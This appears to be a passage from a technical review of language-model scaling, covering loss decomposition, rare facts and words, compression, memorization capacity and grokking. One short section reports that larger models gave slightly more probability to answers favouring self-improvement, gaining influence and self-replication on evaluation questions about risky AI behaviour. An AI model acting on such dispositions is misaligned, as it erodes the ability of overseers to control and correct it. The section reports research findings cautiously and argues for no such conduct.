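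Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments show that a learnable pattern can affect training much as noise does. The researchers took examples that the model had not learned after 400,000 steps, replaced their answers with random wrong ones, and resumed training from earlier checkpoints with these examples as 5% of the data. Over the next 10,000 steps, the replacement made almost no difference to the test loss, even though the correct answers followed exact rules and had no irreducible loss.

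Disagreement between models is better evidence of underfitting. If two models give different probabilities in the same context, at least one must be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by combining the predictions of similar models, many of which differed only in their random seeds, and recording how much the loss fell. Disagreement shrank as models grew, but more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. Some of the loss on hard tokens must therefore be avoidable.

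Agreement proves much less, since models of the same size can make the same mistakes. To estimate these shared errors, the researchers had to assume a value for the irreducible loss. Their main estimate for recent web text was 0.32 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. At 0.32, making a Pythia model ten times as large reduces disagreement by about 37% and shared error by about 48%.

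### When gains on some tokens cancel losses on others

Early in training, a language model's average loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied this slowdown in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and in two larger OLMo models. The slowdown usually came after about 4,000 to 6,000 steps. Afterwards, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model, 2.4% in the one with 472 million parameters and 3.6% in one with 7 billion.

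They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which improvements on some tokens come with losses on others. To measure it, they compared the loss on every token at two points in training and calculated

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of the sizes of the changes).

If the loss falls on every token, D is 0. If it falls by 0.6 on one token and rises by 0.4 on another, the changes add up to −0.2 and their absolute values add up to 1, so D is 0.8. The average improvement equals the average absolute change multiplied by 1 − D.

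During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of the changes that survived cancellation fell from 50% to 5%. This made the average improvement ten times smaller. The changes themselves also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this made the improvement only 1.5 times smaller. Most of the slowdown therefore came from cancellation. The tokens' gradients became more opposed at the same time.

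Cancellation can have causes other than limited capacity. Suppose a model predicting a record of fair coin flips already gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. Any update that lowers the loss on heads must raise it on tails, however large the model is. More generally, the gradients of all the examples cancel exactly at any minimum of the loss, so D should rise as a model approaches a minimum.

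However, larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more directions in which it can improve its predictions of many tokens at once. They found that the tokens' gradients agreed on more parameters in larger models, even though the gradients were more opposed on average. Noise doesn't explain the difference in cancellation, because the text was equally unpredictable for all the models.

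This resembles the interference between common and rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But D treats all tokens alike, so it doesn't show whether rare patterns lose more than common ones. There was also less cancellation over longer stretches of training, so some of the losses were temporary.

### Which gaps close with scale

For their study of how scaling affects different kinds of text, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text. They assumed that the loss on each group falls as a power of the computation C used in training. The ratio between the losses of two groups is then also a power of C:

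loss₁ / loss₂ = (a₁/a₂) × C^(b₂ − b₁),

where a sets the starting level of a group's loss and b sets how fast it falls. If the group with the higher loss also improves faster, the gap narrows.

**Subjects.** On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, most gaps between subjects narrowed as training compute increased. In models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics at 10^18 operations and were within 5% at 10^20. In models trained on filtered web pages, the humanities gap shrank only from 21% to 12%. A model can learn a subject late and still catch up, so these results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' order of subjects.

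**Varieties of English.** The researchers also tested the models on essays, letters and other writing from different countries. The loss fell for every variety, but not equally fast. For each tenfold increase in computation, the gap in loss between Canadian and US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Singapore's gap barely changed, while Nigeria's widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points and Sri Lanka's by 0.5 to 0.9. In the models trained on openly licensed text, Nigerian and Singaporean English started almost level, but their gaps with US English ended at about 5% and 2%.

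Models improved faster on varieties of English with more speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. This fits the idea that groups with little text in the training data gain less from scale. But the number of speakers online is only a proxy for the amount of text, and ten varieties is a small sample.

The gaps changed when the researchers enlarged the model but kept the amount of text fixed. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more text, all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost the same. This suggests that the gaps depend more on model size than on the amount of data, although the paper gives the fixed amount of text as both 500 million and 10 billion tokens.

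The gap between two groups can widen even when a larger model removes the same share of the avoidable loss from each, because the formula doesn't account for irreducible loss. Suppose both groups have a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.5 bits are irreducible in the first group and 0.6 in the second. If a larger model halves the avoidable loss in both, the losses become 0.75 and 0.8 bits, a gap of nearly 7%.

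**Answers about AI behaviour.** Held and colleagues also used 154 sets of questions from the AI company Anthropic about risky AI behaviour, and measured how much probability a model gave to the risky answer. With more computation, models gave more probability to answers favouring self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Answers favouring scheming or resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less likely.

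The averages all stayed within a few percentage points of 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Even the largest models used several thousand times less computation than Chinchilla. The results therefore show small shifts in how weak models complete such questions, and give little evidence of how a capable model would behave.

### The last fractions of a bit

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that an ability can be important even if it accounts for very little of the loss. In Branwen's rough account, a model starts at 8 bits per character and gets down to about 2 by learning letters, words and which words go together. By then its sentences have only begun to make sense. Getting from there to the human level of about 0.7 bits requires long-range grammar, common sense, reasoning and an understanding of other people's intentions.

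One of Branwen's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses 1 bit on the pronoun. That is less than 0.02 bits per character when averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, although readers would notice the wrong pronoun. Describing a character as alive and later as dead adds even less to the average loss, because such mistakes affect only a few words in a long text. Rohin Shah puts the conclusion strongly in his Alignment Newsletter summary, writing that the last fractions of a bit "comprise most of what we call 'intelligence'".

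Branwen compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup or walk down the stairs, and such actions make up most of a life. People differ more in rare decisions, and a single bad one can put someone in prison.

The argument shows that a small share of the loss can contain a large share of ability, but not that training will ever reach that share. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but suggested that those abilities might lie in a part of the loss so small that no feasible increase in scale would reach it. Branwen had raised a similar doubt, that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without learning to reason.

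Nost also expected larger models to become more reliable at what GPT-2 could already do, but not to gain fundamentally new strengths. Nost later withdrew some of the post's claims. Models have since become far more capable than GPT-2 or GPT-3, so at least some of the useful abilities were within reach. This only partly supports Branwen's argument about likelihood, because developers have also trained the newer models with rewards.

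A model could plausibly predict text better than people do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss is equivalent to about 0.46 bits per byte, and in English a byte is usually one character. Branwen's estimate for people is 0.7 bits per character, though the two aren't directly comparable because the texts differ. Some of the remaining gains would come from intelligence in the ordinary sense, and others from knowing millions of names, dates and website layouts that no person remembers.

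Equal reductions in loss can have very unequal effects on measured ability. Held and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the same improvement in loss raises accuracy much more in the middle of the curve than at either end. The effect also depends on which tokens are predicted better. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues identified about 9% of tokens as key tokens. Models that predicted these tokens better also did better on tasks, with a correlation of about 0.96 in magnitude. For the other tokens, the correlation was close to zero.

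## The long tail of rare facts, words and groups

Researchers define the long tail of rare items in two ways, the simpler of which is to set a frequency cutoff. For words, *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) puts the cutoff at about ten occurrences per million.

The other definition needs no cutoff. A source has a long tail at sample size N if, after N items have been drawn, the next one still has a substantial probability of being new. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, expect new sentences to keep appearing even in samples far larger than all the text available for training.

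As a dataset grows, the chance that the next item is new falls slowly. If the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^−α, with α above 1, that chance falls as N^−(1 − 1/α), where N is the number of items already seen. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured α = 1.23 for about 65,000 scholarly concepts. With that value, ten times as much data lowers the chance by only 35%, and about 40 times as much is needed to halve it.

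### What "rare" can mean

Researchers use the word for three different things.

- **A rare fact** links a thing to a property in a way that few texts mention. All the words in it may be common.
- **A rare word** occurs few times in the training text, whatever it is about.
- **An under-represented group** is a set of people who supply or appear in few of the examples. The group itself may be large, and most of the words its members write may be common.

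A fact about a famous thing can be rare. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models for the names of institutions and places and for the years they were founded or opened. For those with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. For those with pages in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% for names and 26% for years.

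A model can also do badly on an example because the example is hard or mislabeled. A hard example may follow a common but intricate pattern. More examples help with rare and hard cases but not with random labels.

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) used this difference to separate rare images from mislabelled ones. They altered two collections of small photographs so that 20% of the images were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. In one version, atypical images appeared once and typical ones twice. After ordinary training, the network had similarly low confidence in the correct label for atypical images and the assigned label for mislabelled ones. When they also showed it randomly flipped and cropped copies, its confidence rose much more on the atypical images than on the mislabelled ones. Towards the end of training, however, it began to memorize the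 wrong labels too.

### Recall of facts by model size and frequency

Much of the research on rare facts began with *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023), which found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the things it asks about. Within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

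Li found the same relationship across many more models. The test has 1,311 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the field of an obscure computer scientist. For 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the fitted relationship is approximately

accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

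This gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. Model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. For the models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

The questions come in seven levels of obscurity. Making a model ten times as large raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. Among the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 has an overall accuracy of 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 has 80.5%. The best models reach only 22% to 28% on the hardest level, partly by guessing. A model can score lower without knowing less if it declines to answer more often, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% when the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 74%.

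Li's method itself produces some of the rise with model size. Li used six reference models of increasing size to define the levels, and dropped questions that a smaller one answered correctly and a larger one did not. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, follow model size about as closely, though only ten of the models had published SimpleQA scores.

Smith and colleagues measured the effect of topic frequency as well. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. As a proxy for how often a topic appears in training data, they used S, the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

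quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these values for the most common and the rarest topic in the study.

| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
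| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to this fit, having ten times as many works on a topic raises a model's score about as much as doubling the model's size. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. To reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters by the published formula, or about 50 trillion by the researchers' estimate. Both figures are far outside the range of the data.

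Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. However, the number of works on a topic reflects both how often a model has encountered the topic and how many papers it can choose from. For climate change, a model can choose the ten papers it has learned best from more than a million, while for rural school dropout it has only 32 to choose from.

Comparing the papers themselves partly avoids this problem. The typical paper that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a model with 405 billion. Larger models therefore recall more obscure papers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that only training experiments that vary frequency and size separately could establish the cause.

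A model may also recall one answer to a question and miss the others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with more than one documented answer. The most common failure was to give only some of the documented answers. Larger models gave complete answers more often.

### How a popular fact displaces a rare one

A model can give a popular fact in place of a rare one with similar wording, an effect called knowledge overshadowing. Suppose that for every text giving the population of Paris, Texas, a hundred give the population of Paris, France. A model that ignores the word after the comma will assign the Texan figure a probability of 1/101. This adds 6.7 bits to the loss on texts about the Texan city but only 0.014 bits on texts about the French one, or 0.08 bits on average. Learning to use the word therefore reduces the average loss very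 little, even though a model that ignores it gets nearly every question about the Texan city's population wrong.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that such errors increase with the logarithm of the popular fact's advantage in frequency. The earlier *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) examines imbalances from 10:1 to 100:1 and predicts the errors by deleting the distinguishing words from the question and checking whether the probability of the answer changes. If it barely changes, the model was probably not using those words.

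Similar confusion may affect people who share a name. In Li's test, models recognized computer scientists with common East Asian names 23% of the time and those with distinctive names 45% of the time, after controlling for citations.

Larger models recall more rare facts, but they may also be more prone to overshadowing. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that the error rate rises with the logarithm of model size, and *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) suggests that larger models generalize the popular association to the rare case more quickly. Li's recall questions mostly concern a single obscure thing and include details to prevent confusion, while overshadowing experiments pair a rare fact with a popular competitor. A model could therefore learn more facts as it grows and still confuse a larger share of such pairs.

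### Rare words

Algayres and colleagues tested whether models can use words they have seen only a few times. They took pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", then swapped "cat" and "boat". A model passes if it gives the original sentences higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing would pass half the time. The researchers tested eight kinds of model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million.

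In this test of meaning, accuracy on words that occurred once in the training text was about 30 percentage points lower than on the most frequent words, though still above chance on average. The drop was smaller for grammar. On agreement between words, as in "the archivist takes" and "the archivists take", it was 13 points for models trained on the smaller text and 8 for those trained on the larger one. A model can often recognize a plural ending without having learned the word it is attached to.

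On words seen equally few times, models trained on 100 million words also did better than models of about the same size trained on 10 million. A word that occurs four times in the larger text is only a tenth as frequent as one that occurs four times in the smaller text. If the models had no spare capacity, the extra text should have made such rare words harder to retain. Instead, the models trained on more text seem to have learned more about the surrounding language, which helped them interpret the few examples they had.

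The researchers also trained a model that treats every word as a single token. When trained on 10 million words, it did better than chance on the meaning of words it had seen only once, but when trained on 100 million, it did no better than chance. They suspect that the model forgot these words because it lacked capacity. But the larger text also had nearly twice the vocabulary, and the result comes from only one type of model.

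When a test sentence contains a rare word, placing a training sentence with the same word before it can partly make up for the model having seen few examples. This raised accuracy on the rarest words by about 5 points on average.

### Where the missing probability goes

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so we can't directly check whether a model gives rare sentences too little. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by creating artificial languages. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence x they calculated

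error(x) = log p(x) under the new model − log p(x) in the artificial language.

A negative error means that the model underestimates the sentence. The models did this for most test sentences, and more severely for rarer ones.

Some underestimation is inevitable because the average error over sentences drawn from the language equals −KL(data‖model), which is negative for every imperfect model. The larger errors on rare sentences are more informative, though length probably explains part of them, since long sentences tend to be improbable and errors add up from token to token.

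The missing probability went to malformed sentences rather than common ones. The researchers damaged test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens up to 30 times, and the models gave too much probability to the heavily damaged ones. Among equally improbable strings, the models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences and overestimated that of nonsense. Forward KL divergence penalizes such overestimates only lightly.

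Lack of capacity can't easily explain these errors. One of the new models had the same design and size as the model that generated the language, so it could in principle have matched the language exactly. By about its fifth pass through the training sentences, this model gave even the rare ones nearly the right probability, but it still underestimated the probability of new ones.

Training on up to 30 million fresh sentences reduced the errors, but the improvement levelled off. This was a short run by current standards, at most about 11 tokens per parameter. The remaining errors could come from too little data or from a training procedure that failed to find the best parameters.

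Nobody seems to have repeated this test directly on models of current size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem. A model has to give some probability to a huge number of rare tokens. If it generates an unsuitable one, that token becomes part of the context and can make the rest of the text worse. Larger data sets reduce this problem only slowly because they keep introducing new items that the model sees just once.

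### Rare groups in image classifiers

The best-known evidence that limited capacity harms rare groups comes from image classifiers. A network can be compressed by pruning, which sets many of its parameters to zero, or by quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of compression on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but for 170 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

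Besides rarity, poor labels and similar classes helped explain why pruning affected some images more than others. The 85 participants in one study judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images on which pruned and full networks disagreed, compared with 9% of other images. The task was to distinguish very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

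In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning away 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows error rates before and after pruning. The rates after pruning are calculated from the reported relative changes. A false positive is a non-blond person labelled blond, and a false negative is a blond person labelled non-blond.

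| Group | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19% → 27% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 63% → 68% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Young men | 0.8% → 0.9% | 60% → 66% | 2.3% → 2.5% |
| Older men | 1.1% → 2.3% | 67% → 72% | 2.5% → 3.7% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize that false positives rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and they link this to the scarcity of blond men. That scarcity doesn't explain the result well, because the false positives for men are non-blond men labeled as blond, and non-blond men are common. False negatives, the errors on blond people, rose proportionally more for women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Total errors rose by about half for older men but only 8% for young men, which is the clearest sign of harm to a smaller group.

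The full network already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, so most of the disadvantage for blond men, the rare group, existed before pruning.

These networks also differ from models of whole texts or images because a classifier learns how probable a label is for a given picture, not how probable the picture is. It can ignore everything about blond men that doesn't help it judge hair colour, whereas an image generator would have to model their faces as well.

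### What compressed language models forget

Compressed language models also tend to lose rare facts first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways and tested them on 16 tasks. Three of the methods were practical forms of pruning and quantization, and four were random, such as adding noise to the parameters or removing layers. They then counted how often each answer appeared in a large public text collection.

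Of the facts the models knew before they were damaged, they lost those with rare answers sooner. For capital cities, the correlation between survival and how often the country and capital appeared together was 0.42. For science questions it was 0.38. When the prompt gave the answer as a code, so the model didn't need to remember it, the correlation was only 0.08. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one that was more frequent than the correct one (in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model).

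*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model's intermediate results are stored less precisely. The facts lost most often were those that few other models knew.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes another study of eleven compression methods that found the opposite. Models lost more of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci explain the conflict by distinguishing the subject of a question from its answer, since a question about a famous country can have a comparatively rare answer. In questions about capitals, more frequent capitals survived compression longer when the country's frequency was held constant. The country's frequency made little difference once the capital's was held constant.

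How knowledge is tested also matters. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a pruned Llama model kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. Pruned models also got much worse at multilingual tasks, perhaps the closest parallel to the rare groups in image classifiers. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models can still choose the right answer from a list when they can no longer write it. *Saying, Not Knowing* finds that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define.

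Moderate quantization does much less damage than heavy pruning. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that storing models in 4 or 8 bits per parameter caused some loss of factual recall, mostly in smaller models, but no severe loss.

These experiments don't show what a small model would learn if it were trained from scratch. Random damage doesn't depend on which facts are useful, yet it removed much the same facts as pruning methods that choose parameters by their effect on sample text. The most likely explanation is that training stores rare facts so weakly that any disturbance can erase them. This could also happen in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

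### Too little capacity or too few examples

A model may fail to recall a rare fact because it lacks the capacity to store the fact or because the training data contained too few examples of it. The table lists experiments that could distinguish these causes.

| Change to the training | If capacity is short | If examples are too few |
|---|---|---|
| More new text with the same mixture | Recall stops improving | Recall keeps improving |
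| More unrelated text, same number of examples of the fact | Recall falls | Recall holds steady or improves |
| Fewer competing facts, same number of examples of the fact | Recall improves | Recall changes little |
| Larger model, same text | Recall improves | Recall may also improve |

The last experiment is the most common but the least informative, because larger models also learn more from each example. Either cause could therefore explain the relationships that Li and Smith and colleagues found between model size and recall.

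The evidence from the other comparisons is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models stopped improving on rare artificial tasks despite very long training, which suggests that capacity was the limit. Gu and colleagues' biography experiments also suggest this, since removing some facts helped models learn the rest, though it also made the remaining facts more frequent. *LongTail-Swap* suggests otherwise, since most of its models handled equally rare words better after training on more text.

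Li's comparison of models over time provides indirect evidence for a capacity limit. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on Li's factual questions rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month for models of the same size, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test that depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers now often train small models on far more text than before, which should have eased any shortage of examples. But the extra text may contain few of the facts that Li asks about, and the data are also consistent with a gain of up to 4 points a year.

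A model can also store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

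By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly.

The definitions exaggerate the difference, because a model counts as having stored a fact after one success but as knowing it only after four. The original passage may also help the model guess. Wikipedia is a favourable case too, since developers often train on it repeatedly. Even so, a wrong answer about a rare fact is weak evidence that a large model never learned it.

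Later steps can also hide rare knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that post-training can teach a model to avoid obscure questions, and that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens. If a model gives the correct rare answer a probability of 3% and the software samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95%, that answer may never appear in the output, although it would be visible in the model's probabilities.

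## How capacity is divided between memorization and generalization

A model can give a correct answer from memory or by working it out. If the training text includes the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer, a model that later produces those digits may have stored them or may have learned to multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorization from generalization by measuring how much information a model holds about a particular training set beyond general knowledge of such data.

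### Measuring memorization in bits

Let X be the training data, M the trained model and R the process that produced the data. H(X | M) is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who has the model. Then

total information stored = H(X) − H(X | M),

unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | R, M).

Generalization is the difference between the two, which is the part of the stored information that R would also provide.

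Nobody knows R for real text, so Morris and colleagues use a stronger language model as a reference. They measure memorization by taking a passage's surprisal under the reference and subtracting the lower of its surprisals under the reference and the trained model. If a passage has 200 bits of surprisal under the reference and 150 under the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the passage has 210 bits under the trained model instead, the measure is zero.

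Random data make the measurement exact. The researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token uniformly at random from 2,048 options. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. A model can therefore encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only by memorizing at least part of it.

"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on random data sets of different sizes. The models stored small data sets completely. On larger ones, the amount they stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store data.

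Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, unintended memorization rose until the data reached the model's capacity, then fell. Loss on new text rose as the data approached capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, which leads it to learn general patterns.

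The measured fall in memorization depends partly on the reference model, which is larger and was trained on more text. If a small model predicts a training passage worse than the reference model does, its measured memorization of that passage is zero, even if it still stores some of the details.

Models trained on more data than they could memorize still memorized some unusual texts. In a model with 20 million parameters trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token. The rest of the training text probably helped little in predicting these passages, so memorizing them reduced the loss a lot.

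### Why estimates of capacity differ

Other experiments give lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, had models store random facts, each stating a relation between two things. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, had very small models store random answers.

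| Study | What the model stored | Setup | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 100,000 to 20 million parameters, a million steps | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 to 49,920 random facts | One layer, up to 40,000 exposures per fact | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences | Adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, up to 16,000 steps | at least 2.00 |
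| Song and Ye | One random answer per example | About 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, training that discourages memorization | 0.785 |

These are the amounts that models stored in training, so the true limits could be higher. The amount stored depends heavily on how often a model sees each fact. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times.

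Song and Ye's low figure probably reflects their training method. They used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Their models also stored only the answers, not the whole sequences. Song and Ye use the figure to compare their own models with one another.

Measured capacity also depends on which parameters researchers count. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width. But in their setup, every new person or place adds a row to the table of token representations, and in the largest models this table contains 99% of the parameters. When they count all the parameters, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter.

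Models need less capacity to store data that has structure. If Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is also Ann's, so a model that learns this rule has to store only one of the two facts. Basareh and colleagues found that narrower models could store such data. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so whether a model learned the rule depended on how they trained it.

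### What a large model has to leave out

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes of plain text, at roughly four bytes per token. Morris and colleagues give a lower figure for a corpus of this length, around 7 terabytes, but even that is over 200 times the model's capacity.

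A corpus's size on disk overstates how much a model would have to store to memorize it, because much of any text is predictable. The refitted Chinchilla law puts the irreducible loss at 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token, so the unpredictable part of the corpus is about 4.9 terabytes. That is still more than 150 times the model's capacity, which is about 0.017 bits per training token.

These figures are rough because they extrapolate from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 3,500 times as large. Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter would give a capacity of only 7 gigabytes. On any of these estimates, the model can store at most a small fraction of its training text word for word.

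With so little capacity, a model does best by storing whatever lowers the loss most per bit. It will mostly drop facts that appear only a few times and the exact wording of individual texts.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues from theory rather than measurement that structured knowledge takes up most of a model's effective capacity, leaving orders of magnitude less room for random facts than the parameter count suggests. Li, whose test of rare-fact recall appears in the previous section, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link model size to factual knowledge, but that range describes models that had nothing else to learn.

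### Grokking as a race between two processes

Capacity limits how much a model can memorize, but it doesn't determine what the model learns first. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early and learns to solve new examples only much later, so it appears to memorize before it learns the general rule.

Song and Ye studied grokking with division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. They trained small transformers on half of the 12,656 possible problems for p = 113 and tested them on the rest. The training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which a model with about 55,000 parameters could store at 0.785 bits per parameter.

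One might expect grokking to begin at about that size, since larger models have room for all the answers. But many models with more than enough capacity solved new problems as soon as they had learned the training ones. To explain this, Song and Ye measured two times for each model size:

- **Memorization time** is the number of passes through the data that a model needs to learn random answers containing as much information as the real ones.
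- **Generalization time** is the number of passes it needs to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems.

Memorization time depended mainly on the fraction f of the model's capacity that the data would fill, and was roughly 12·e^(11f) passes. A model needs about 3,100 passes to memorize data that would fill half its capacity, 190 if they would fill a quarter, and 37 if they would fill a tenth. Generalization time also falls as models grow, but more gradually, roughly halving when the number of parameters doubles.

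This produces three ranges of model size. The smallest models learn neither the training answers nor the rule. Medium-sized models have room to memorize the answers, but they learn the rule faster than they could memorize, so they generalize without delay. Larger models memorize faster than they learn the rule, and grokking appears. For p = 113, Song and Ye's fitted formulas imply that memorizing the answers and learning the rule take equally long at about 245,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the answers.

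Across ten primes, the model size at which the measured times crossed correlated almost perfectly with the size at which every run grokked, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller. The formulas also predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168, because the data would take too long to memorize. Song and Ye found a few exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

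The experiment covers only tiny models and one kind of problem, and the gap between predicted and observed sizes changes with the training settings. A model may also memorize some answers while it learns the rule, so generalization time doesn't purely measure how long the rule takes to learn. Still, the results are good evidence that spare capacity alone doesn't make a network memorize first.

### Image generators usually generalize first

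Diffusion models tend to show the opposite order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was more than three times as close to one training photograph as to any other.

A generator with 4 million parameters reached its best image quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs it was trained on. It began copying those photographs after about 300 steps per photograph. With 1,024 photographs, copying began at roughly 300,000 steps, so the model produced good new faces without copying for about 200,000 steps.

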